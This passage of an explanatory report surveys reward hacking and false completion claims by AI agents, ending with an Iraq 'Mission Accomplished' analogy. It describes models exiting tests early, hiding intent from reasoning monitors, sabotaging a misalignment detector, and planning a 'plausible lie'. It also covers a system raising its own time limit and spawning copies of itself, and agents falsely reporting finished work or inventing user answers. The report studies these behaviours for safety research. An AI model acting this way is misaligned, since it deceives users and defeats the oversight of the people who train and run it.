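While the model trained, Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o, a weaker OpenAI model, to look for signs of cheating. One version of this monitor read only the model's actions, such as commands and code edits, and its final answers. Another also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. Both exploits left recognizable text in the code, so the researchers could later find them with a simple text search and count how many each monitor had caught.

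| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Test skips caught | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The monitor that read only actions would have missed 600 out of 1,000 early exits, while the one that also read the reasoning would have missed 70. Legitimate programs also contain commands that end them, which may be why early exits were harder to recognize from actions alone. The model's reasoning was often blunt, and OpenAI gives "Let's hack" as an example.

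About a fifth of each monitor's alarms matched neither exploit. Some of these alarms caught other kinds of cheating, which the monitors were also meant to flag. In some tasks, for example, the model wrote placeholder code where the tests checked very little, or recovered the official solution from leftover files.

The early exit was so common that OpenAI's researchers noticed it at the same time as the monitor flagged it. The monitor found the test skipping first, but Baker and colleagues doubt that people would have taken much longer. The monitor is probably more useful for exploits that work in only a few environments, which a person checking a small sample could easily miss. When the researchers used such a monitor to penalize a model's reasoning during training, the model cheated less at first, but with further training it learned to cheat without revealing its intent.

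### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that a model that learns exploits such as leaving a test early can also start to behave badly in situations unrelated to tests. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow kind of bad behavior leads to many others.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes the study, in which researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined malicious people, and pretend to follow safety rules while hiding other aims, though nobody had trained it to deceive.

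In one test, the model was supposed to help write code for the safety study itself, but it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, probably to avoid being caught. In another, when researchers asked about its goals, the model wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to hack Anthropic's servers and that admitting this would lead to its shutdown. It settled on a "plausible lie" about wanting to help people.

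Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned in programming tasks, which would make the problem easy to miss. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a later experiment on the same question, lists three measures that worked in Anthropic's study: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting.

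Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable, greatly reduced the misalignment, while strict warnings against cheating increased it. The proposed explanation is that a model that cheats despite a warning also learns to break rules, which carries over to lying and sabotage, whereas a model that has permission learns only the exploit. Anthropic now uses the method to train its Claude models, in case some cheating goes unnoticed.

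### A replication that included early exits

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so a correct solution would fail. The instructions hinted at two ways to pass anyway. The model could exit before the tests compared anything, or recognize the test inputs and return the answers the tests expected. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies in a version of the environment that blocked these exploits.

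They then averaged ten measures of misalignment into a single score. In one test, the model learned that a company was about to introduce a system for detecting misaligned AI, and the model had information it could use as blackmail to prevent this. In another, it was a trading assistant that could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. The other eight measures came from conversations with an automated auditor.

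Misalignment rose as the models began to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. There was no such rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Inoculation prompting worked here too. Models told that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" still cheated, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

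The scores do not separate the two exploits, so they don't show whether exiting early has a different effect from returning memorized answers. The result also comes from one model and one set of problems, and honest work on those problems could never earn the reward.

### Did the documents cause the misalignment?

One objection to Anthropic's study is that the researchers first trained the model on documents describing the exploits. Researchers generate such documents to resemble ordinary internet text, and a model trained on enough of them usually behaves as if it believes them. If the documents presented cheating as something a misaligned AI does, a model that learned to cheat might also have begun to behave like a misaligned AI in other ways.

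*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* supports this objection. It reports that reinforcement learning without any documents produced a model that cheated but did not become severely misaligned.

The replication by Jose and Stastny is at least partial evidence to the contrary. The models described above became more misaligned without training on any documents, so such training is not necessary. But those models received hints about the exploits, so the result does not show what happens when a model discovers an early exit by itself, as OpenAI's did.

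A second experiment in *Shallow Beliefs* suggests that documents meant to prevent the effect can strengthen it. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The model then spoke favorably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not seen the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's association between cheating and misalignment, even though they contained arguments against it.

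The effect also varies between models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) reproduced Anthropic's study at the UK AI Security Institute using four open models of different sizes. The models learned to cheat consistently, but only some of them became misaligned, and not in every run. The instruction to cheat produced the highest average misalignment, the opposite of Anthropic's result. Golechha and colleagues agreed with a reader that the rates were too low and too uncertain to conclude much from them about inoculation.

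In these experiments, learning to leave a test early sometimes led to much worse behavior, but often didn't. The outcome seems to depend on the model and on what it has already learned to associate with cheating.

### A time limit within the agent's reach

An agent that is running out of time may benefit from a longer episode. This happened with The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI, the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia developed in 2024 to automate machine-learning research. It used language models to propose ideas, write and run code to test them, and write up the results as papers. It produced hundreds of papers in a week.

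Dharna and colleagues collected an account from developers who gave their system two hours to finish running its code. The developers recall that in one case, the experiments took too long and hit this limit. The system edited the code to raise the limit to four hours instead of making the code faster.

In another run, the system added a command that made its script launch a new copy of itself. Each copy launched another until the script crashed. The developers describe both edits as attempts to run for longer and so improve the chance of success.

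If an experiment needs three hours and the limit is two, an honest fix would require the system to cut the running time by a third, which could take a lot of work and might not be possible. Raising the limit only requires changing one number. The account doesn't mention any training that had rewarded the system for such edits. A language model that can edit code may try the easiest change that would let its experiment finish.

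The developers say that such attempts are "easy to spot and patch" at present, but they ask what a more devious agent might try and how people could oversee it. The simplest patch is to put the time limit where the agent can't change it. This one was in code that the system could edit. If the surrounding software had kept its own clock, it could have stopped the experiment after two hours regardless of the system's edits.

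Models can also learn to take longer without changing any limit. When Xiaomi trained a coding model on test results alone, its attempts grew rapidly longer, and more of them reached the maximum length. One remedy in *MiMo-V2.6* is to subtract some reward from successful attempts that are much longer than other successful attempts at the same task. The deduction is

X × [(L/L* − 1 − d)/(s − d)]^y,

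where L is the length of the attempt, L* is a reference length taken from the successful attempts, and X is the largest possible deduction. An attempt can exceed the reference by a fraction d without losing anything, and it loses the full amount once it exceeds the reference by s. The value in brackets always stays between 0 and 1, and y controls how steeply the deduction rises. With invented settings of X = 0.3, d = 0.1, s = 1 and y = 1, an attempt 55% longer than the reference loses 0.15, and one twice as long loses 0.3.

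This avoids the mistake in the wolf-and-sheep game, where a long failed chase lost more points than a crash. Failed attempts lose no points for length, so a struggling model gains nothing by giving up. As long as X is less than 1, a slow success also still scores higher than a failure. The deduction applies only to tasks that the model solves often enough, so it can work longer on hard ones.

### Where early exits still appear in 2026

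Recent training reports focus more on leaked solutions than on early exits. The tests come from real bugs that someone has already fixed, so the fix is often available on the internet, in the project's history or elsewhere on the computer. A model that finds the fix can pass the tests without solving the problem.

*MiMo-V2.6*, from October 2026, calls these leaks "a recurring failure mode" and gives five examples, such as installing a newer version of the software and copying the fix from it. Before training, Xiaomi removed leftover files and blocked internet access. It then had an agent search for ways to cheat, fixed them, and repeated this until the agent found no more. During training, a grader gave no reward for confirmed cheating, which stayed below 2% of attempts. That figure may not include early exits, because the report's rule for cancelling a reward refers only to outside or leaked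 answers.

*MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an early training run in which copying was much more common. In an environment for adding features to software, copying occurred in 12.33% of all attempts but in 42.84% of those that earned a reward. Most of the tasks were too hard for the model, which failed all eight attempts on about 82% of them in an initial check. Copying therefore supplied a large share of the successes that training could reinforce. Zhang and colleagues removed the leaks and protected the test files. Their examples of cheating do not include early exits either.

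Some models look for leaks even when there are none. Gui gave nine models 20 hard tasks from three large projects, including Linux, after removing the later history and blocking the internet. Nearly all of them still searched for the answer, mostly on the harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 was an exception. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash did search, for example while repairing a video decoder. This is compatible with the low rate in Xiaomi's report, because Gui counted failed attempts and chose tasks hard enough to provoke them. Gui's test could not have revealed an early exit, since the models could read files but not change them.

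Other reports from 2026 show that interference with test runs has not disappeared:

- *The Verification Horizon* (2026), published in June, describes an agent working on the web browser qutebrowser whose planned change affected which tests the software would skip.
- *FrogNano* (2026), a September report on training a small coding agent, screens every attempt for changes to how the testing software finds and selects tests.
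- *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), from October, includes ending execution early among the exploits that its researchers describe to models in training documents.

Only the qutebrowser case records a model interfering in this way. The other two show that researchers still consider the exploits worth screening for or studying.

Published rates of cheating rarely separate one exploit from another. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model an overall cheating rate of 37.5% on coding problems that had no honest solution, or 20% when the instructions told it not to cheat. The corresponding rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45% and 37.5%. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by METR, which tests AI models, that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts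 at an early version of one set of coding tasks. Its methods included elaborate ways of stealing the grading criteria from the testing software, to find answers rather than end the test.

Early exits have probably become less common because they are easier to fix than leaked solutions. Many environments share the same testing software, so a developer can block the exploit in all of them by repairing one bug, as OpenAI did. Solutions can leak from a different place in every project, and Xiaomi's search agent kept finding new leaks after each round of repairs.

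## Language-model agents that declare unfinished work complete

Most language-model agents can still end their own runs by calling a finish tool or sending a final message, even when a developer has repaired the testing software. In tests from 2026, agents often stopped with most of their time or actions unused, and some reported success on work they had not finished.

### Stopping early and claiming success

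Suppose a user asks an agent to update ten web pages and it updates six. If it stops and reports that four remain, it has stopped early but told the truth. If it reports that it updated all ten, it has also made a false completion claim. The agent may have miscounted and had no sign that anything was wrong. But if the output of its commands showed that four updates failed, it had evidence against the claim when it made it.

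Researchers can detect early stopping by comparing the agent's work with the task. To find false claims, they also have to read the agent's final report. To find out whether the agent had evidence against a claim, they have to read the whole run, including the results of its commands. Most studies measure only one or two of these three things.

### Patient advocates that finish too soon

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on the work of a patient advocate, who helps people get care after a clinician recommends it. Its 47 simulated cases are based on real ones that expert advocates had reviewed. In one, a patient's walker has broken. The agent has to find out what her insurance covers, get a prescription, arrange a replacement and confirm that it has arrived. It needs her permission before contacting most of the other parties.

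Each model attempted every case three times, for a total of 1,974 runs. An agent could take up to 150 actions, such as asking a question or submitting a form, and the harness showed it how many remained. The agent ended the case by calling the finish tool with a report that was supposed to link each claim to evidence. It received a description of the goal but not the list of outcomes the software would check.

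Agents failed to reach all the required outcomes in 1,053 runs. They ended 744 of these runs (71%) by calling the finish tool, while 219 reached the action limit. Only 3% of the early finishes came before the agent had changed the state of the case.

The models differed widely. Gemini 3.7 Flash took an average of 46 actions, and all 87 of its incomplete runs ended before the 150-action limit. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, reached that limit in 54% of its runs.

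Reviewers then read the final reports without knowing which model had written them or how the run had scored. They found 717 that clearly claimed completion, and 233 of those claims (32%) were false. When Claude Opus 5 clearly claimed to have finished, it was right 88% of the time, compared with 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures depend on difficult judgments, and the first two reviewers agreed only moderately, so others settled their disagreements. The count also excludes the 34% of reports that mixed finished and unfinished work.

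The 233 false claims amount to about 22% of the incomplete runs, so most agents that left work undone did not clearly claim to have finished it.

An agent that truthfully reports finishing a task may still have made false statements along the way. In one case, a patient who wanted a mobility scooter allowed Claude Opus 5 to contact his primary care office and sign a consent form for that office. The agent ticked a box certifying that he had reviewed when the consent would end and how to revoke it, although it had never asked him. It later told a wheelchair clinic that he had consented to an evaluation there, but its own conversation with him showed that his consent covered only the primary care office. All 16 runs that reached every required outcome in this case included a false authorization on the same form.

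Vasudevan and colleagues also cite Laksh Advani's *From confident closing to silent failure* (2026), a study of "false success" in agents. One of the tests it covers is τ²-bench, in which a language model plays the user. By their summary, false success accounts for 45–48% of failures in parts of τ²-bench where only the agent can change the records, and 3% where the simulated user can change things too. In AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, it accounts for 75.8% of failures among runs in which agents assessed their own work. The 3% figure could mean that an active user catches unfinished work, or that agents in those tasks more often fail in other ways, which would reduce the share without making false success rarer.

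### Longer tasks and earlier stops

Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *SkillHorizon* that agents on long tasks stopped with much of their allowance of time or actions unused, so running short was not the only reason they stopped. The researchers gave five models 1,050 simulated business tasks, such as rebooking passengers and publishing linked documents. A simple rule-based program had already completed every task, which proved that each was possible. The researchers measured a task's size by the number of tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, in that program's tool calls and their results. The smallest tasks took up to 64K tokens and the largest up to a million.

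An agent could make as many tool calls as the rule-based program had made on the same task, plus half the number of the program's calls that carried out business operations. To stop, the agent had to send a final answer and then confirm, when prompted, that it was sure. Its instructions allowed it to stop with work unfinished if it accurately reported what remained and explained why.

The table shows how often agents stopped with less than a quarter of the task's goals met and more than half of their allowance left. The middle column covers only failed final answers, and the last covers all runs.

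| Size of task (tokens) | Share of failed final answers | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 64K | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Up to 128K | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| Up to 256K | 15.3% | 7.5% |
| Up to 512K | 31.4% | 18.2% |
| Up to 1M | 54.0% | 36.3% |

The increase does not depend on the exact cut-off. If the researchers had required agents to have more than 60% of their allowance left, the share of failed final answers on the largest tasks would still have been 47.5%.

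Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped earliest. When it gave a failed final answer on the largest tasks, it had typically met 1.2% of the goals and had 96.1% of its allowance left. GPT-5.6 Sol had typically met 17.1% and had 53.9% left. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 11 of 81 pages using 172 of a possible 1,715 tool calls. When the harness asked whether it was sure, it confirmed without doing any more work.

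Grok 4.6 succeeded on 52.4% of the largest tasks. In one, it arranged all 256 bookings, making 3,571 tool calls and recovering from 170 errors. So a language model could complete at least some of these tasks under the same harness.

SkillHorizon measures how often agents stop, but not how often they lie about having finished. Its table would count an agent that met 2% of the goals and admitted this the same way as one that claimed to have finished.

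### Claims that do not end the run

A tighter time limit leaves agents less opportunity to stop early. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 90 minutes for each of 46 tasks, which included repairing scientific software and reproducing published experiments. The agents worked by typing commands in a terminal. A grader scored each run from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and counted a score of at least 0.95 as a solution.

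Time ran out in 79% of the unsolved runs, and agents stopped on their own in 19%. (The breakdown covers 660 runs, although the benchmark's other totals imply 732 unsolved ones.) In SkillHorizon, about 91% of failed runs ended with the agent's final answer. The limits probably explain part of the difference, since SkillHorizon gave larger tasks a larger allowance, while this benchmark's limit was fixed at 90 minutes.

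Agents stopped by themselves in 124 runs. In 14 of these, which Li and colleagues call "false finishes", the agent had reached a score of at least 0.75. Seven models stopped on the same legal task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and roughly 20 minutes left. Other early exits came much sooner, and Kimi K2.6 had an average score of only 0.11 when it stopped by itself.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., October 2026) extended the benchmark to 77 tasks and the time limit to three hours. GPT-6-astra solved the most tasks, 37, followed by GPT-5.6-sol with 32. This time the harness checked each completion claim and resumed the run if the work failed the check, so an agent could claim completion many times in one run.

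GPT-6-astra typically first claimed to have finished a task after 7 minutes, and GPT-5.6-sol after 8. On tasks they never solved, GPT-6-astra claimed completion an average of 24 times, GPT-5.6-sol 17 times, and MiniMax M3 58 times. Four other models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok-4.6, often waited 1.5 to 2.5 hours before their first claim and averaged 3 to 14 claims per unsolved task.

Across all the models, 92% of completion claims came from runs that never passed. The share of runs that ended in a false claim could be different, because an agent can make many claims in one run. An agent that claims completion 58 times in a run that never passes adds 58 to the total, while an agent that succeeds on its first attempt adds one.

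### False reports in real coding sessions

Benchmarks tend to use tasks that agents find hard, so they probably overstate how often agents fail in everyday work. In 2026, researchers used Claude Opus 5 to search the transcripts of 8,600 real sessions between people and coding agents for "overselling", which they defined as leaving the user with a materially better impression of the work than the evidence supported. An agent oversold its work if its claim contradicted the output of its commands, or if it reported a check it had never performed.

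The researchers found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions. A case counted as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into use. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe finding, to reduce false alarms.

In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a software design and record the answers. The tool for asking questions was broken, and all 16 questions came back with no answer. The agent invented a specific decision for each question and saved the decisions in a file that other agents would treat as settled. When the user asked where the answers had come from, the agent admitted it had made them up.

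A milder case is hard to judge. An agent added a link to a website's menu, published the change, and listed the link as verified. It had never seen the menu, because the page required a login, but it had written the link itself and knew the site had updated.

The severe cases are the closest measure of false claims that an agent had evidence against. The researchers did not count a claim as blatant if, for example, the agent had only misread a log, but they did count invented results, even without evidence of intent to deceive. The 1.8% is not comparable with the 32% of clear completion claims that were false in BABA-Bench, because it is a share of all sessions, most of which may have gone well.

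### When a false claim pays

Training that rewards agents for appearing to succeed may be one cause of false claims. Suppose completed work scores 1 and an honest report of unfinished work scores 0. Let w be the average score for a false claim. If the grader accepts half of the false claims and scores the rest 0, w is 0.5. If it catches every false claim and deducts a point for each, w is −1.

An agent whose work has a probability p of being complete can expect a score of

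p + (1 − p)w

for claiming success. If the grader never penalizes false claims, w is at least 0, and the agent should claim success however unlikely it is to have finished. With w at −1, it should do so only if p is above 0.5. With w at −3, p has to be above 0.75.

The value of w also determines whether further work is worthwhile. Suppose the agent could raise the probability that its work is complete from p to q, at a cost of c in time or effort. It should keep working if

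(q − p)(1 − w) > c.

In an invented example, p is 0.6, q is 0.8 and c is 0.15:

| Average score for a false claim | Gain from further work | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | Claim success now |
| 0 | 0.20 | Keep working |
| −1 | 0.40 | Keep working |

A grader that accepts half of all false claims of completion gives the agent a reason to stop, even though the work has a 40% chance of being incomplete.

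An agent that overestimates its progress would behave the same way without any such incentive. If it thinks p is 0.95, it believes further work can raise the probability by at most 0.05. Even with w at −1, the agent expects to gain at most 0.10 by continuing, so it stops. A penalty for false claims would therefore do little to change the behavior of an agent that wrongly believes it has finished.

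### Agents that do not know what remains

An experiment in BABA-Bench helps separate these explanations. Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a list of steps known to reach every required outcome, and kept the tasks, tools and grading the same.

| Model | Incomplete runs without the list | Incomplete runs with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87 of 141 | 4 of 141 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 67 of 141 | 3 of 141 |

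Gemini 3.7 Flash had ended all 87 of its incomplete runs before the action limit, so its early stopping almost disappeared. If it had stopped because claiming success was easier than doing the work, it could have done the same with the list. The result suggests that it usually stopped because it did not know what remained or how to do it. But the list also saved the agents a lot of searching, so it reduced effort as well as uncertainty.

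Agents that broke the rules in BABA-Bench did not appear to be saving effort either. When the same model completed the same case both with and without breaking a rule, the rule-breaking run took six more actions on average.

Li and colleagues blame false claims of completion on weak self-checking. In their benchmark, the tests visible to an agent covered only simple examples and the format of the answer, while hidden tests with harder inputs determined most of the score. An agent could therefore pass all the visible tests and still have work to do. A more careful agent would have written harder tests of its own, but one that stopped after passing the visible tests had some reason to believe it had finished.

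Poor self-checking is a better explanation for agents that stop when nearly finished than for agents that stop after meeting 1% of the goals. It also cannot fully explain the invented interview answers, because the agent had received no answers to misread.

### Context limits and short training runs

Many of the agents in SkillHorizon stopped well before they would have run out of context, the limited amount of text a language model can take in at once. A lack of room therefore probably doesn't explain why they stopped. The harness replaced older parts of the conversation with a summary once the input reached about 200,000 tokens. In its typical failed run on the largest tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash had used only 3.9% of its allowed tool calls. If those calls were about as long as the rule-based program's, they would have added about 60,000 tokens at most. GPT-5.6 Sol also stopped after 11 of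 81 pages without needing a summary.

In BABA-Bench, the harness gave the agent the eight most recent exchanges and an up-to-date file of everything it had learned, rather than the full, growing conversation. Agents still ended most of their incomplete runs themselves.

Liu and colleagues found that runs with at least one summary met 71.3% of their goals on average, compared with 37.0% for runs without one. They note that this difference doesn't show summaries help, because an agent that stops early never reaches the point where it needs one.

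Short training episodes could also explain why agents declare unfinished work complete. Suppose a developer ends each episode after 100 steps and rewards only work the agent has submitted. On a task that needs 300 steps, the agent can then earn a reward only by submitting unfinished work within the first 100. It might learn to stop after doing about as much work as fit into a training episode.

Gemini 3.8 Flash's results on the travel tasks in SkillHorizon do not fit the simplest version of this explanation. Multiplying the average share of bookings completed by the number required gives an estimate of how many it completed.

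| Size of task (tokens) | Bookings required | Average share completed | Bookings completed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 64K | 16 | 96.7% | 15 |
| Up to 128K | 32 | 88.5% | 28 |
| Up to 256K | 60–70 | 57.1% | 34–40 |
| Up to 512K | 120–144 | 2.0% | 2–3 |
| Up to 1M | 224–320 | 0.4% | about 1 |

If the model had learned to stop after a fixed amount of work, it should have completed at least 30 or so bookings in the larger tasks too, but it completed almost none. The number of bookings may understate its effort, because a booking counted only if the environment accepted it. Still, the collapse suggests that task size affected the model's decision to stop. A weaker version of the explanation could still hold, because a model trained on short runs might have learned that it could not finish a very large task and that trying was not worthwhile.

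Researchers could test whether the length of training runs affects when agents stop by training copies of the same model on runs of different lengths. Longer runs should delay stopping, but they could also teach agents to continue after the useful work is over, which can do harm. In the second version of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, Li and colleagues found 65 runs that finished with a noticeably lower score than they had after 30 or 60 minutes, mostly in games and puzzles, where a later move can ruin earlier progress.

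### The same model under another harness

Liu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 of their finance tasks in Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents. It succeeded on 42, compared with nine under the harness in the main experiment. The number of failed final answers dropped from 38 to eight.

An experimenter who saw only the original 18% might have concluded that the model could not do the work. But the comparison does not show which part of the harness caused the difference, because in Codex the model called the business tools directly, reached them through a different provider, and summarized long conversations differently.

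The comparison also does not show that Codex kept the model from giving up near the start of a task. On the full set of finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had already met 86% to 94% of the goals on average under the original harness, even on the largest tasks. It failed mostly because part of the final result was missing or wrong. The improvement in Codex therefore probably came from completing nearly finished work correctly. A similar comparison on the document tasks, where the model had stopped after 11 of 81 pages, would be better evidence about early stopping.

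### Mostly error, with some room for exploits

An exploit should give an agent a higher return than doing the task as intended. In BABA-Bench and SkillHorizon, a false claim of completion gains the agent nothing, because software checks what it has done. An agent that could have finished the task gets a lower return by stopping early. By that standard, most of the early stopping in these tests is error rather than exploitation.

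The same behavior may have been an exploit during training. If a grader accepted reports because they looked convincing, an agent could have learned to write such reports and kept writing them when they were no longer rewarded. None of these benchmarks can confirm this, because they test finished models and don't examine the rewards used to train them. This would also explain false claims of success better than it would explain early stopping in general, since most incomplete runs in BABA-Bench did not end with a clear claim of success.

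The repeated claims of completion in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 are harder to classify. A false claim there takes the agent little time, and the harness checks the work in response. If the work passes, the run ends, and if it fails, the agent learns that something is wrong. An agent that often claims completion might be overconfident, or it might be using the harness to test its work. A penalty for each false claim would help distinguish the two, because an agent that was only testing its work should then make fewer claims.

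In a real coding session, a false report can succeed if the user believes it. The 1.8% rate of severe overselling suggests that blatant or harmful cases are uncommon, but in some of them the agent's reasoning showed that it knew a claim was false. Those are the strongest candidates for exploits in the 2026 evidence.

### Harnesses that refuse to finish

The most direct remedy is to let the run continue after the agent claims to have finished. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-6-astra typically made its first such claim after 7 minutes, but it took a median of 24 minutes on the tasks it solved. A harness that accepted the first claim would probably have ended many successful runs too early.

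GPT-5.6-sol solved seven of 46 tasks in the first version and 14 of 47 nearly identical tasks in the second. Checking the model's claims may have contributed to the increase, but Li and colleagues also doubled the time limit and repaired faults in the tasks and the harness. They did not run the same model with and without the checks, so the size of the checks' effect is unknown.

Refusing to let an agent finish can be expensive when it has no realistic chance of success. Every model spent at least 83% of its budget on tasks it never solved. GPT-6-astra spent an average of $664 on each unsolved task, compared with $101 on each solved one. Across all models, the third hour accounted for about half the spending but only 21% of the solutions. These estimates ignore discounts for text a model has already processed, so the real cost of the later hours would probably be lower. A practical harness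 would still need a spending limit, and should let an agent stop if it honestly reports that it can't finish.

Asking the agent to reconsider takes fewer resources but is much less effective. All the agents in SkillHorizon were told to compare their results with the goal before stopping, and the harness then asked them to confirm that they were finished. In more than half of the failed final answers on the largest tasks, the agents had still left most of the work undone and most of their allowance unused. BABA-Bench required its agents to link their claims to evidence, but 32% of the clear completion claims were still false. Such a requirement would prevent a false finish only if the harness checked the evidence and rejected the report when the evidence was inadequate.

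### Separate checkers and lists of requirements

A separate checker can be a set of tests, a person or another language model. Tests are the most reliable if they cover the whole task, but users often give agents work that has no tests. A model can compare the agent's report with the output of the agent's commands, as Claude Opus 5 did for the coding sessions. That study used the method to find misleading reports afterward and did not measure whether the method would have prevented them.

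An unreliable checker becomes less useful if the agent can keep trying. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts unfinished work 2% of the time and each attempt is independent. If an agent makes 24 false claims, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38%. A harness can reduce this risk by limiting the number of claims or by requiring the agent to change something before it tries again.

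Giving an agent a detailed list of steps has produced the best measured results so far. In BABA-Bench, such a list raised the share of runs that reached every required outcome without breaking a rule from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. But the list specified whom to contact and in what order, which someone has to work out first. A list of only the required outcomes would be easier to write but would probably help less.

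General advice appears to have a smaller effect. All the agents in BABA-Bench could read a guide to obtaining a patient's consent. Among runs of the same model, agents took at least one action without the necessary permission in 29% of runs where they read the guide and 39% of runs where they did not read it. Since the agents chose whether to read it, the guide may not have caused even this difference. In the coding sessions, some agents skipped reviews that their written instructions required, after deciding that a change was too small to need one.

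## "Mission accomplished": Iraq, May 2003

On May 1, 2003, President George W. Bush announced that major combat operations in Iraq had ended, speaking on an aircraft carrier off the coast of California in front of a banner reading "Mission Accomplished". American troops stayed for more than eight more years, and about 97% of US military deaths in the war came after the speech. Many people now treat the event as the classic case of a government declaring success too soon, much as an agent does when it falsely claims to have completed a task. But the wording of the speech was more careful than the banner's, and some of the decisions that historians blame for the later violence were made weeks before or after it.

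### What Bush said had ended

The White House's *President Bush Announces Major Combat Operations in Iraq Have Ended* (2003) makes a narrower claim than the one people remember. Bush said the United States and its allies had prevailed in "the battle of Iraq" and were now securing and rebuilding the country. He said the coalition still had to bring order to dangerous areas, find leaders of the old regime, search hundreds of sites for chemical and biological weapons, and help Iraqis set up a government. This would take time, he said, and the coalition would stay until it had finished.

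He also called Iraq one victory in a wider, continuing war on terror. His passage about al-Qaeda begins "Our mission continues", which is hard to reconcile with the banner.

Ari Fleischer, then the White House press secretary, later said that the phrase "major combat operations" was deliberate. In the Miller Center's *The 'mission accomplished' moment*, he recalls that the White House knew fighting was continuing in Fallujah and elsewhere in the Sunni triangle, an area near Baghdad. However, the title of the White House's background page for the event, *President Bush Announces Combat Operations in Iraq Have Ended* (2003), leaves out the word "major".

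### Where the banner came from

The crew of the carrier, the USS Abraham Lincoln, really had completed a mission. The ship was heading home after a deployment of almost ten months and more than 100,000 miles, the longest ever by a nuclear-powered carrier, according to the same background page.

Six months later, with attacks in Iraq increasing, reporters asked Bush about the banner. He said the crew had put it up and that his own staff "weren't that ingenious", as the Taipei Times (2003) reported. Fleischer's successor, Scott McClellan, then said the White House had produced the banner. Democratic presidential candidates accused Bush of blaming the Navy for something his staff had staged.

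McClellan gave a fuller account the next day, in the White House's *Press Briefing by Scott McClellan* (2003). He said people on the ship had suggested the banner to mark the end of their deployment and had asked the White House to help make it. A reporter asked whether the president's staff had also chosen to place it behind him, in view of the cameras. McClellan said only that the staff work closely with the people at any event site. When another reporter asked whether Bush had wanted viewers to think the war was over, McClellan answered that the mission of the people on board was accomplished.

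HeraldNet's *Lincoln's banner haunts Bush* (2007) reported that Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary at the time of the speech, disagreed with the White House's account. Rumsfeld had told the journalist Bob Woodward that he had the phrase "mission accomplished" removed from a draft of the speech. Bush said in his last news conference as president, in January 2009, that the banner had been a mistake.

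### Four phases and an end state

US military planners divide a campaign into phases so that commanders can assign forces and tasks to each one. RAND, a research organization that studied the Iraq planning for the US Army, describes the result in *After Saddam*. US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, planned four phases:

1. Build international support and prepare to deploy.
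2. Weaken Iraqi defenses and prepare the battlefield.
3. Carry out major combat operations.
4. Stabilize and rebuild the country.

Bush's speech announced the end of Phase III, but the plan's end state belonged to Phase IV. The table compares the conditions for that end state with the situation around the time of the speech.

| Condition in the plan | Situation in spring 2003 |
|---|---|
| A representative government | The regime had collapsed, and no Iraqi government had replaced it |
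| The ability to defend Iraq's borders | The Iraqi army had largely dispersed |
| The ability to maintain internal security | The police had dispersed too, and looters had wrecked much of the infrastructure |
| No weapons of mass destruction | The search had just begun |

US inspectors reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. The absence of stockpiles was therefore the only condition that already held in May 2003, but the coalition could not yet confirm it.

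The planners had expected Phase IV to be long. In August 2002 they allowed 90 days for major combat but set no length for Phase IV. General Tommy Franks, the head of Central Command, told Bush that the United States should leave when Iraqis could govern effectively, not on a fixed date. RAND found that no member of the National Security Council challenged this.

Franks also expected the number of troops to grow after major combat, perhaps to 250,000, until the coalition had met its end-state objectives. Even that might have been too few. In Bosnia and Kosovo, peacekeepers had needed about 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants. For Iraq's 25 million people, the same ratio would be 500,000 soldiers.

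Senior civilian officials, however, intended to reduce the US force to between 30,000 and 40,000 by the fall of 2003. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, told Congress before the war that it was hard to imagine needing more troops to stabilize Iraq than to defeat its army.

### Planning for the day after

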